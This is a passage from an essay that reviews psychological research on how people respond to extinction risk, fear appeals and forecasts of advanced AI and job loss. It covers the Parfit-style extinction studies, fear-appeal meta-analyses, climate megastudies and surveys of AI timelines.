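In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or the last two. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the total war would kill about 83 million more. Parfit expected most people to say the first difference is greater. He thought the second was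 very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and humanity might then have a future far longer than its past.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a version of this comparison to the British and American public and to Oxford students, in studies of about 2,500 people. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the step from 80% to 100% as judging extinction "uniquely bad".

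The researchers assigned people at random to different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth promised that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The students saw only the basic version and the one with the very good future. So did a separate group recruited through effective altruism channels, all of whom named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The shares who judged extinction uniquely bad were:

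| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit correctly predicted the public's answer. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel so strongly for the victims, and nearly all of those deaths happen in the smaller catastrophe too. The zebra version supports this, since few people grieve for individual zebras. But people are also used to thinking of zebras as a species to conserve, which could produce the same answers. The sterility version is a cleaner test because nobody dies in it. It doubled the share in Britain, but the increase in America narrowly missed statistical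 significance.

Participants could have worked out everything in the reminder for themselves, so its effect suggests that many had not thought about the lost future. Some may also have guessed from it which answer the researchers wanted, and given that answer. The version with the very good future had the largest effect, but it changed the scenario as well as directing attention to the future, because participants were told that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its members. Participants in the basic version had to guess whether humanity would recover, and anyone who doubted it could reasonably think that most of the future was already lost at 80%.

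These answers do not clearly show numbness to large numbers. Someone who counts the deaths of living people accurately will call the first step greater because it kills four times as many, but so will someone who has grown numb after the first few million deaths. In this experiment, most of the public differ from Parfit in whether they count people who do not yet exist, and whether they should is a moral question. The 86% among people committed to reducing existential risk does not show that this judgement led them to the cause. They could have learned it afterwards, and only 28 of them answered the basic question.

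In surveys and experiments between 2022 and 2024, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues went on to study how much priority people give to preventing human extinction from any cause (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). Asked about the issue alone, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first sample's median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, but they thought the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention should be the highest priority. In a Chinese sample, the figures were 15% and 40%.

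Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about all of humanity. Thinking about the city first cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when these participants divided resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues, they gave hardly more to preventing extinction than the others did. Another group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and most passed the practice questions, but their priorities didn't change either. People may grasp the number of deaths when an experimenter helps them but still not use it to decide what matters most. Or they may have reasons for their priorities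 that the surveys did not measure, such as a stronger duty to people who are suffering now.

### When one of the deaths is one's own

In all of these studies, people judge a catastrophe as outside observers. But anyone who believes AI may kill everyone also believes it may kill them. Suppose a doctor told the friend who is keeping the pension that they had a 5% chance of dying of heart disease within ten years. The friend would lose the same years of life to heart disease as to AI. Even if the other 8.3 billion deaths meant nothing to them, AI would be as serious a threat to them as heart disease. Scope insensitivity can shrink the concern that further deaths ought to add, but it can't remove a person's concern for their own life, so it can't by itself explain why someone ignores a personal risk.

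This argument assumes that dying with everyone is at least as great a loss as dying alone. If death is bad because of the life a person would otherwise have had, the two losses are equal, but the deaths differ in other ways. Someone who dies alone may leave a grieving family without an income. If everyone dies, nobody is left to grieve or to need an income, so life insurance has no point. Some people might also mind death less if the world did not carry on without them. But their partner and children would die too, which most parents would think much worse than leaving them bereaved. Numbness to large numbers also shouldn't weaken people's concern for their families, who are a few people they know well.

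The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people have even more to lose from extinction than this. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He imagines that you will live out your natural life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He expects that most people would be dismayed, and that many of their activities would seem pointless, such as cancer research, whose benefits may be decades away.

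The dismay might only be grief for children and friends who would die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but with no later generations to come, people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Scheffler observes that the certainty of our own deaths doesn't make our activities lose their value in this way. If he is right, our confidence that others will outlive us does more to make things matter to us than any belief in a personal life after death, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* puts it.

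Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, replies that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. Friendship, music and nursing the sick do not obviously depend on later generations. The sterility version of Parfit's comparison is close to Scheffler's second case, but it gives him only limited support. Only the step from 80% to 100% sterility would end humanity, yet 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought the step from none to 80% made the greater difference. But they were judging a written description rather than living in a world without children.

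In Scheffler's scenarios, humanity's end is also certain, whereas the friends give humanity a 95% chance of surviving the decade. A researcher who accepts that figure can still expect patients to benefit from a cure. We should therefore not expect the friends to be as demoralized as the people in James's novel, and their continuing to work does not refute Scheffler. But if he is even partly right, a person would lose more to extinction than to heart disease, which makes it harder to understand why anyone would respond less to extinction.

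Kahneman's account of images may help explain this. If "AI kills everyone" makes people picture a ruined city full of strangers, their concern will depend on that picture, and they may never imagine their own death as part of it. The neglect would then come from failing to picture themselves among the victims, rather than from failing to count the victims. None of these experiments tested this, but researchers could do so by asking some people about the death of everyone and others about the death of "everyone, including you and your family".

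Scope insensitivity matters more when people decide whether to help prevent the catastrophe. In the earlier illustration, a career change with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it saved about eight lives in expectation, nearly all of them other people's. Someone who feels no worse about the deaths of all 8.3 billion people than about a thousand deaths would value the same work at a millionth of a life. Scope insensitivity could therefore help explain why one of the friends has not changed careers, but not why that friend is still paying into a pension, a decision that depends on their own chance of living to collect it.

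## Fear, avoidance and the sense that one can do something

People who learn of a danger to their own lives usually look for a way to escape it. A smoker can quit, and a driver can wear a seat belt. Nobody can take a comparable step against extinction by AI. Psychologists who study frightening messages have a theory about what people do when they can't act against a danger.

### Judging the threat, then the remedy

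Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model describes two judgements that people make when they hear of a danger. First they judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they give it no further thought. If it seems serious, they become afraid and go on to judge efficacy, meaning whether an action would reduce the threat and whether they can take it.

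Efficacy therefore includes both response efficacy, the belief that the action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives examples of messages aimed at each. A response-efficacy message described vaccination as the most effective protection against tetanus. A self-efficacy message described how easily readers could protect themselves from a cyber-attack by logging out and choosing secure passwords.

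People try to control a danger when they see an effective action they can take. If they are frightened and see no such action, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists common ways people do this, such as avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described similar reactions in 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. They also noticed that some people become hostile toward whoever warns them.

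On this model, individuals seem to have little hope of reducing the danger from AI. Storing food has almost no response efficacy against a catastrophe that kills everyone. Writing to a politician is easy, so self-efficacy is high, but one letter is very unlikely to prevent extinction. A person frightened by AI would therefore mainly try to reduce the fear, perhaps by deciding that the experts exaggerate or by no longer reading about AI.

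That doesn't describe the friend who is keeping the pension, because that friend still puts the risk at 5%. Witte's model doesn't account for someone who accepts a threat, looks for a useful response, finds none and gets on with life. Researchers have mostly applied it to health campaigns, where the recommended action usually works and ignoring it is usually a mistake. With AI, someone would first have to establish that an action is worth taking. The model also leaves out responses that don't depend on controlling the danger, such as spending a pension early.

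Researchers could separate avoidance from acceptance by telling people that they can do nothing about a risk and then asking them how likely the risk is. This should lower the estimates of people who are managing their fear, but not of those who have accepted the risk.

### What happens when researchers frighten people

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles on fear appeals, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

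On average, the frightening message moved people towards its advice by 0.29 standard deviations, a measure written *d*. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would have the higher score about 58% of the time. The effect varied with the message and the advice:

| Kind of message | Effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
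| Includes no such statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends acting once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends acting repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses how severe the harm is | 0.23 | 125 |
| Stresses severity and the reader's own risk | 0.39 | 78 |

Messages that included statements about efficacy had about twice the effect of those that didn't, as Witte would expect. But messages without them also worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired on average. Some experiments did produce negative results, and effects varied widely, so the averages don't rule out that some audiences react badly. Raising the level of fear from moderate to high made no difference, although that comparison rests on only 21 samples.

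A message without a statement about efficacy doesn't necessarily leave its readers feeling helpless. Most people already know, for example, that quitting smoking protects their health. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked separately at messages that cast doubt on the recommended action, in a pool of 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. These messages still had a positive effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons. However, the doubt could be mild. One message warned that people can get HIV even when they use a condom, but a condom is still well worth using. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has no similar way to protect themselves.

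Bigsby and Albarracín also found that messages had a larger effect when they stated that the action works (0.35) than when they left this out (0.18). Assuring people that they could carry out the action, the other part of efficacy, made no detectable difference. Only one study in their pool varied the two kinds of statement independently, so the comparison is mostly between different experiments. If the finding holds for AI, telling people how easy it is to email a politician would achieve little while they doubt that such emails make AI safer.

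*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) applied a stricter test, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. This supports Witte more closely than the larger reviews do, but only six experiments met the criteria.

The larger reviews are also limited, because much of their evidence concerns what people say shortly after reading something. In about four-fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues classified by delay, researchers measured the outcome on the same day. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them from 2020 or later, and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus had no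 effect on how many people got vaccinated.

Fear appeals also seem weaker when the danger is shared. For environmental and social topics, Bigsby and Albarracín put the effect at 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, put it at 0.24 for the same topics. Both estimates for these topics rest on fewer than 15 samples. Low response efficacy could explain the weaker effect, since one household can't stop pollution, but people may also care less about the environment than about their own health.

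### Frightening people about a shared danger

Climate change is a better comparison for AI, because it threatens everyone and one person's efforts barely affect it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One described the consequences of climate change in gloomy terms. A control group read a literary passage.

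Afterwards, participants said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. They could also work through up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But people who saw it completed fewer pages than the control group, and in the main analysis none of the 11 interventions increased the number of pages completed. Among people who doubted climate change, the gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies.

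Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that dwelling on an enormous problem may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which is close to what Witte would predict. They also point to a simpler explanation. The interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the task. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for completion time. Either way, sharing a post takes almost no effort, so a surge of posts about AI and extinction wouldn't show that more people were working to prevent it.

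A second experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), focused on collective action. It randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of 17 climate messages or to a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign petitions, join climate groups, donate money provided by the researchers, and write their representative a letter, which the researchers delivered.

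The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others. It raised public advocacy, such as joining groups and committing to attend marches, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. A message that combined frightening forecasts with talk of injustice and solutions was less effective. One about America's responsibility for past emissions had no detectable effect.

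Madalina Vlasceanu, who worked on both experiments, says in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) that she used to assume people had to be scared into action, but that scaring them doesn't work for collective action. Her conclusion goes further than the results. Another of the most effective messages warned that pollution was spoiling America's sacred landscapes and urged readers to fight it "before it is too late". A third, about how climate change would raise people's living costs, also performed well. The message about forecasts and injustice differed from the most successful one in too many ways to attribute its weaker result to fear alone.

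The evidence that efficacy matters is better. In follow-up studies, Goldwert and colleagues found that the most successful message worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that they could bring about change, and that the promise of positive emotions also contributed. Much of the message concerned collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can succeed. That belief may explain why someone writes a letter despite knowing that a single letter achieves almost nothing.

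But a campaign of a million people might be very likely to win, and just as likely to win without any particular one of them. The successful message may work because it turns attention from a member's chance of making a difference to the campaign's chance of winning. It could also draw on real victories, such as the climate provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act, and campaigners against AI risk have fewer of these.

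It is also unclear how long such effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted the participants again after two weeks and detected no difference between any message and the control group, but only about a quarter replied, too few to rule out a lasting effect. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel 2026) tested ten well-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Several were persuasive, but the results also showed that a short message can do little to build support for action. Both experiments concerned climate change, and researchers have only begun to run comparable tests of warnings about AI and extinction.

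### Not wanting to know

People can avoid learning about a risk even before any message has frightened them. Economists and psychologists call it information avoidance when someone knows that information is available and has free access to it but chooses not to learn it. Investors, for example, tend to check their portfolios less often when the market is falling.

The closest parallel to a fatal risk with no remedy may be Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. The child of a parent with the disease generally has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they did. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were too optimistic about their chances. They also made decisions about things like retirement much as people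 without the disease do, whereas people who knew they had it made quite different choices.

One could reasonably defend not reading every article about AI by saying that bad news is useless to people who can't act on it and would only spoil the years they have left. This defence is weaker for people who avoid learning whether they have Huntington's disease, because they could act on a diagnosis. Those who knew theirs often retired earlier or reconsidered having children. Similarly, people who avoid the subject of AI still have to decide how much to save.

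The parallel is imperfect because the genetic test gives a definite answer, whereas estimates of AI risk differ enormously. Someone can read a great deal about AI risk, become more anxious and still not know which estimate to believe, so they have less to gain from seeking information than people at risk of Huntington's disease do.

### Reminders of death

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s to explain how people live with the knowledge that they will die. They argue that people reminded of death first push the thought away by distracting themselves or telling themselves that they are healthy. Once the thought is no longer conscious, people defend whatever makes them feel part of something lasting, such as their nation, their religion or their own good standing.

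If this is right, warnings about AI should be unusually hard to face, because human extinction would leave nothing lasting to take comfort in. The theory would then predict hostility towards people who give them, especially from anyone whose self-respect is tied to technological progress.

The evidence for the theory is disputed, however. In one of its best-known experiments, published in 1994, Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about their own death and then judge two essays, one praising the United States and one criticizing it. Students who had written about death preferred the essay praising their country more strongly than other students did.

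Many Labs 4, a large replication project, repeated this experiment. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had advised on, and others designed their own. In the version published in 2022, which covered 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, Richard Klein and colleagues found no effect with either procedure.

Pyszczynski and two other defenders of the theory, Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger, had already replied to an earlier draft, objecting that the project included laboratories with fewer participants than its own plan required. When they left those out, they found the predicted effect in the laboratories that had used the advised procedure. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data under many combinations of rules for leaving out participants and laboratories, and most of the results favoured no effect. The defenders were right to hold the project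 to its plan, but an effect that appears in only a few of the reasonable analyses is weak support for the theory. One failed experiment doesn't refute the theory either, since hundreds of others have tested it, although many were small.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory in a different way, by comparing fear appeals that used the word "death" with those that did not. According to the theory, mentioning death should make a message less effective if following its advice would lower people's self-esteem, as when it tells committed smokers to stop. The average effect was −0.11 when such messages mentioned death and 0.48 when they did not. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the figures come from only 18 and 6 samples, and it was not statistically significant. This is too little evidence to support or dismiss the theory. Information avoidance explains much of the same behaviour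 and requires only the assumption that people dislike bad news.

### Does worry about AI lead to action?

Researchers who study "AI anxiety" often measure worries other than fear of extinction. A questionnaire by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, still in common use in 2025, has 21 items about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its misuse or malfunction, and unease about humanlike machines. None is about human extinction, and a person could score highly just from fear of unemployment.

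Opinion polls separate the two fears better. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In YouGov polls the same year, about four in ten were concerned that AI might end the human race. The questions differed, so the gap is only approximate, but job loss clearly worries more people. Neither figure measures distress, since people can tell a pollster they are concerned but rarely think about AI.

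There is more research on climate anxiety. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues then studied students and other young adults in 32 countries. Greater climate anxiety was linked to worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries, to more environmentally friendly behaviour, such as saving energy, in 24, and to activism in only 12. These are correlations, so anxiety may cause action, or people who act may read more about the problem and become more anxious. But worried people don't always feel paralysed, and worry seems to be more closely linked to small private acts than to political ones.

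Private acts may have less appeal as an outlet for worry about AI than for worry about the climate. A person anxious about the climate can take a train instead of a plane and feel they have done their part, but giving up a chatbot is less obviously connected to preventing extinction. The fear of nuclear war may be a better comparison in this respect. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed four decades of research on how Americans thought about nuclear war. Most expected to die if one broke out, yet few said they worried about it often, and most did nothing to prevent it.

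Those who did campaign against nuclear weapons stood out for how much the issue mattered to them and for their belief that citizens could influence governments. That fits Witte's account, but the belief may not have come first, since people who join a campaign and see it win something may then come to believe in their influence. The friend who left marketing may likewise have become more confident that individuals can reduce the risk from AI after taking a job whose purpose depends on that being true.

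## What happens when people are told when advanced AI will arrive

Warnings about AI often include a date, which affects how much a person stands to lose. Someone who is 40 now and would otherwise live to 80 would lose about 36 years of life in a catastrophe in 2030, but about six if it happened in 2060. If people respond to the size of that loss, a nearer date should worry them much more. Political scientists have tested a similar idea with forecasts of job losses, and nearer dates did not cause more worry.

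### When the public expects advanced AI

How people react to a date may depend on what they expected before they heard it. Between June and October 2024, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedish adults whether AI would lead to various developments and, if so, when. Their answers to four of the questions were:

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
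|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

Most Swedes, then, did not expect the kind of AI that could kill everyone. But the question allowed only "will" or "will not", so it couldn't record small probabilities. Both of the friends who give extinction a 5% chance could have answered "will not" and still been worried. More people expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job as well as humans. These answers are consistent if people imagined an AI that could outwit a government but couldn't do some manual jobs, such as cutting hair.

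The dates AI researchers give also depend on the wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their own question resembles the one about occupations, which may have made their respondents more sceptical. The views of the 72% who answered "never" may therefore be closer to the researchers' than they appear.

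In the United States, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults, found that 75% thought companies would develop AI that performs as well as skilled experts, and 67% thought they would develop AI far beyond the best humans. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents had just read descriptions of these systems and a statement that several large companies were working on them, and the question covered a "wide range of tasks" rather than all jobs, so the poll doesn't establish that Americans expect more from AI than Swedes do.

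The public has also been giving early dates for years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a report from January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, put the American public's estimate at a 54% chance that within ten years machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Answers differ so much between surveys that many respondents are probably making up a date when asked.

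Comparing the public with experts is fairer when both answer the same question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) answered the same questions in April and May 2026. In one, they forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by a benchmark from the organisation METR. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

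The public's forecast for the near future was much closer to the experts'. When the survey began, the best AI could manage tasks of an hour and a half. The public expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and the experts expected 3.4 hours. If progress continued at the pace the public expected for 2026, AI would manage eight-hour tasks around the end of 2027, ten years before the date the public gave. Experts also expected a slowdown, but a much smaller one. People often underestimate steady doubling, which could explain the public's late date even if they had no wish to believe AI was far off. In May, during the survey, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a new model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year.

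Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute counted an AI as AGI only if it could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so a message that names a single year is far more definite than the forecasts behind it.

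### Three dates for losing one's job

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether the year in such a message matters. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three short texts about "transformative AI" and job loss. The texts gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060.

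According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described experts who predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The control group read no timeline. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's. They also rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for policies such as limits on automation, job retraining, more funding for AI research and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

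In Menon and Zhang's study, people who read a nearer date for advanced AI were generally no more concerned about job loss than people who read a distant one, and no more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Together, the three groups that read a forecast were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but had the same policy preferences. Only the 2060 text significantly raised concern about job loss on its own. The texts may also have led people to expect automation somewhat sooner, but not by enough to change their outlook.

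The results don't show that a distant date frightens people more than a near one, because one significant result beside two non-significant ones is weak evidence that the three effects differ. As an invented example, suppose the 2060 text had raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.09. With four groups of about 610 people each, only the first increase would have been statistically significant, but the difference between the two would have been small enough to arise by chance.

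With two groups of 610, the experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations. The average fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review had an effect of 0.29. If moving job losses from 2060 to 2026 had affected worry that much, Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected it, but they could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

### Why a nearer date should have mattered

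Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s. According to the theory, people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Someone moving house next year may think of a fresh start, but the day before the move they think about boxes. Likewise, people told that advanced AI will arrive in 2060 should think of something vague, like the future of work. People told 2026 should think of their own desk and next year's rent, and therefore worry more.

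Some evidence for this comes from health research. In 2004, Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon found that people felt more at risk from an illness after reading that it strikes people "every day" than after reading that it strikes them "every year". In the seat-belt study, by contrast, a longer period made people take the danger more seriously, because it turned a negligible probability into a noticeable one. A nearer date for AI makes the danger more immediate without changing its stated probability, so the theory should have had a good chance of holding here.

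But the theory treats time as only one kind of distance. An event also seems distant if it happens far away, happens to other people or is unlikely to happen. Anyone who found the 2026 forecast absurd would have seen the event as near in time but unlikely, and the two effects could have cancelled out. This would make the result consistent with the theory, but a theory that can fit a null result so easily is hard to test unless researchers also measure how likely people think the event is.

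The theory's predictions about policy are less clear. Concrete thinking could make people want help sooner, but it could also make them notice what the help would cost. Abstract thinking tends to make people rely on their principles, which may favour a basic income. Menon and Zhang place their result among other studies in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

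### Did people disbelieve the dates, or ignore them?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This explanation is plausible for the 2026 forecast, since that date was less than three years away. If people doubted the forecast for that reason, their doubt was sensible. Two years later, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found only mixed evidence that AI had affected employment, with some signs of losses among young workers in exposed occupations but no clear effect on the whole economy.

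Disbelief is a weaker explanation for the 2030 text, since many people in the AI industry were giving similar dates. Menon and Zhang did not test whether people believed the forecasts, so disbelief remains a guess for both years. It also leaves the 2060 result puzzling. A respondent who was 40 at the time of the survey would be 76 in 2060 and probably retired, and anyone who had expected automation in the 2030s should have found 2060 reassuring. If the 2060 text did raise worry, people were probably reacting to the news that experts foresee such losses, or thinking of their children, rather than working out what the date meant for their own job.

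Menon and Zhang conclude more broadly that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar over a longer period. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. During those nine months of rapid progress in AI, the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

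People's answers change a lot with the wording of the question, which is hard to reconcile with stubbornness. Both could be true if most people have only a rough idea of when advanced AI will arrive. They would then answer differently worded questions inconsistently, but have little reason to revise that idea after reading one more forecast. Reading any of the forecasts did raise concern a little among people in the experiment.

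The texts may also have been too weak a test. Each was short, and nobody saw a second date to compare with the first. Respondents to the oil-pond survey also lacked a comparison. A person who reads only "2030" may just think "in the future". Researchers could check this by asking the same people whether 2030 or 2060 would worry them more. Almost everyone would probably pick 2030, but that would only show that they understand why the date matters. They might still not respond to a date they see alone, which is how dates usually appear in the news.

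On policy, people may simply not think the date changes what the government should do. Someone who already supports retraining has no obvious reason to support it more on learning that the jobs will disappear in 2030. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the general public favoured retraining as well as broader measures such as a job guarantee and a basic income. Experts in the same survey disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If ordinary people think similarly, they would learn little from a date about what they most need to know.

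I find no single one of these explanations sufficient.

### What happens when the forecast is about how many jobs

Menon and Zhang compared groups that had each read a different text. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, reports an experiment that tracked how each person's forecast changed. In May and June 2024, the researchers surveyed full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan, in kinds of work that generative AI seemed likely to affect. Their main analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

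Participants first forecast what percentage of current jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. The median answers were 10%, 20% and 30%. Half then read that a well-known study estimated the share at 14%, and the other half read 47%. Neither message gave a date or named the study. The original estimates were of jobs "exposed" to automation, but the researchers changed the word to "replaced" because they thought "exposed" was ambiguous. Participants then forecast the percentages again.

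| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Left their one-year forecast unchanged | about 70% | about 55% |
| Left their ten-year forecast unchanged | 59% | 46% |
| Effect of reading 47% rather than 14% on the one-year forecast | +1.0 points | +0.7 points |
| The same effect on the ten-year forecast | +3.6 points | +2.3 points |

The last two rows follow from Aoki and colleagues' estimates of how far people's forecasts moved towards the figure they read. In Japan, each extra percentage point in that figure raised the ten-year forecast by 0.11 points. The two messages were 33 points apart, which implies a difference of about 3.6 points in the forecasts (33 × 0.11). People responded to the information, but their forecasts moved only about a tenth of the way towards the figure.

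Giving a little weight to one unnamed study is reasonable, particularly for people who already have a well-founded view. Under Bayesian updating, new evidence should change a belief less the more certain it is. The American answers fit this pattern. On the ten-year forecast, Americans who were not confident in their first answer changed it about three times as much as those who were. But around 20% of American and 10% of Japanese respondents moved their one-year forecast away from the figure they had just read, which suggests that some were answering carelessly or rejecting the message.

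The researchers also left out anyone who answered 0% or 100%, about 500 people from each Japanese group and 200 from each American one. People who answered 0% may have been quite sure that AI would replace nobody, which would make them especially hard to persuade. Including everyone who had been left out did not change the main results.

The messages had some effect on what people said they would do. Among Japanese workers who weren't already using generative AI at work, 75% of those who read the higher figure wanted to use it, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. The forecasts had no detectable effect on wanting to learn about the technology in either country, although that comparison left out the many people who had already started learning.

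Aoki and colleagues also express the Japanese result as a 4.9-point increase in willingness to use AI for every one-point increase in a person's one-year forecast. Reading 47% instead of 14% raised that forecast by only about one point, so the estimate describes much the same five-point gap. It also rests on the assumption that the message affected people's intentions only by changing their forecasts. The higher figure could instead have made generative AI sound more powerful and therefore more useful.

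Americans who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker short-term demand for their jobs and a decline in the skills those jobs require, but they didn't become keener to use AI. The countries may differ partly because more of the Americans already used it. About 70% of them used generative AI privately, compared with about a third of the Japanese.

A forecast may change people's intentions without changing their behaviour. In an earlier experiment, the economist Humlum gave workers experts' assessments of ChatGPT. This changed the workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they started using it. Employers' restrictions and the need for training were common obstacles.

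### From losing a job to losing one's life

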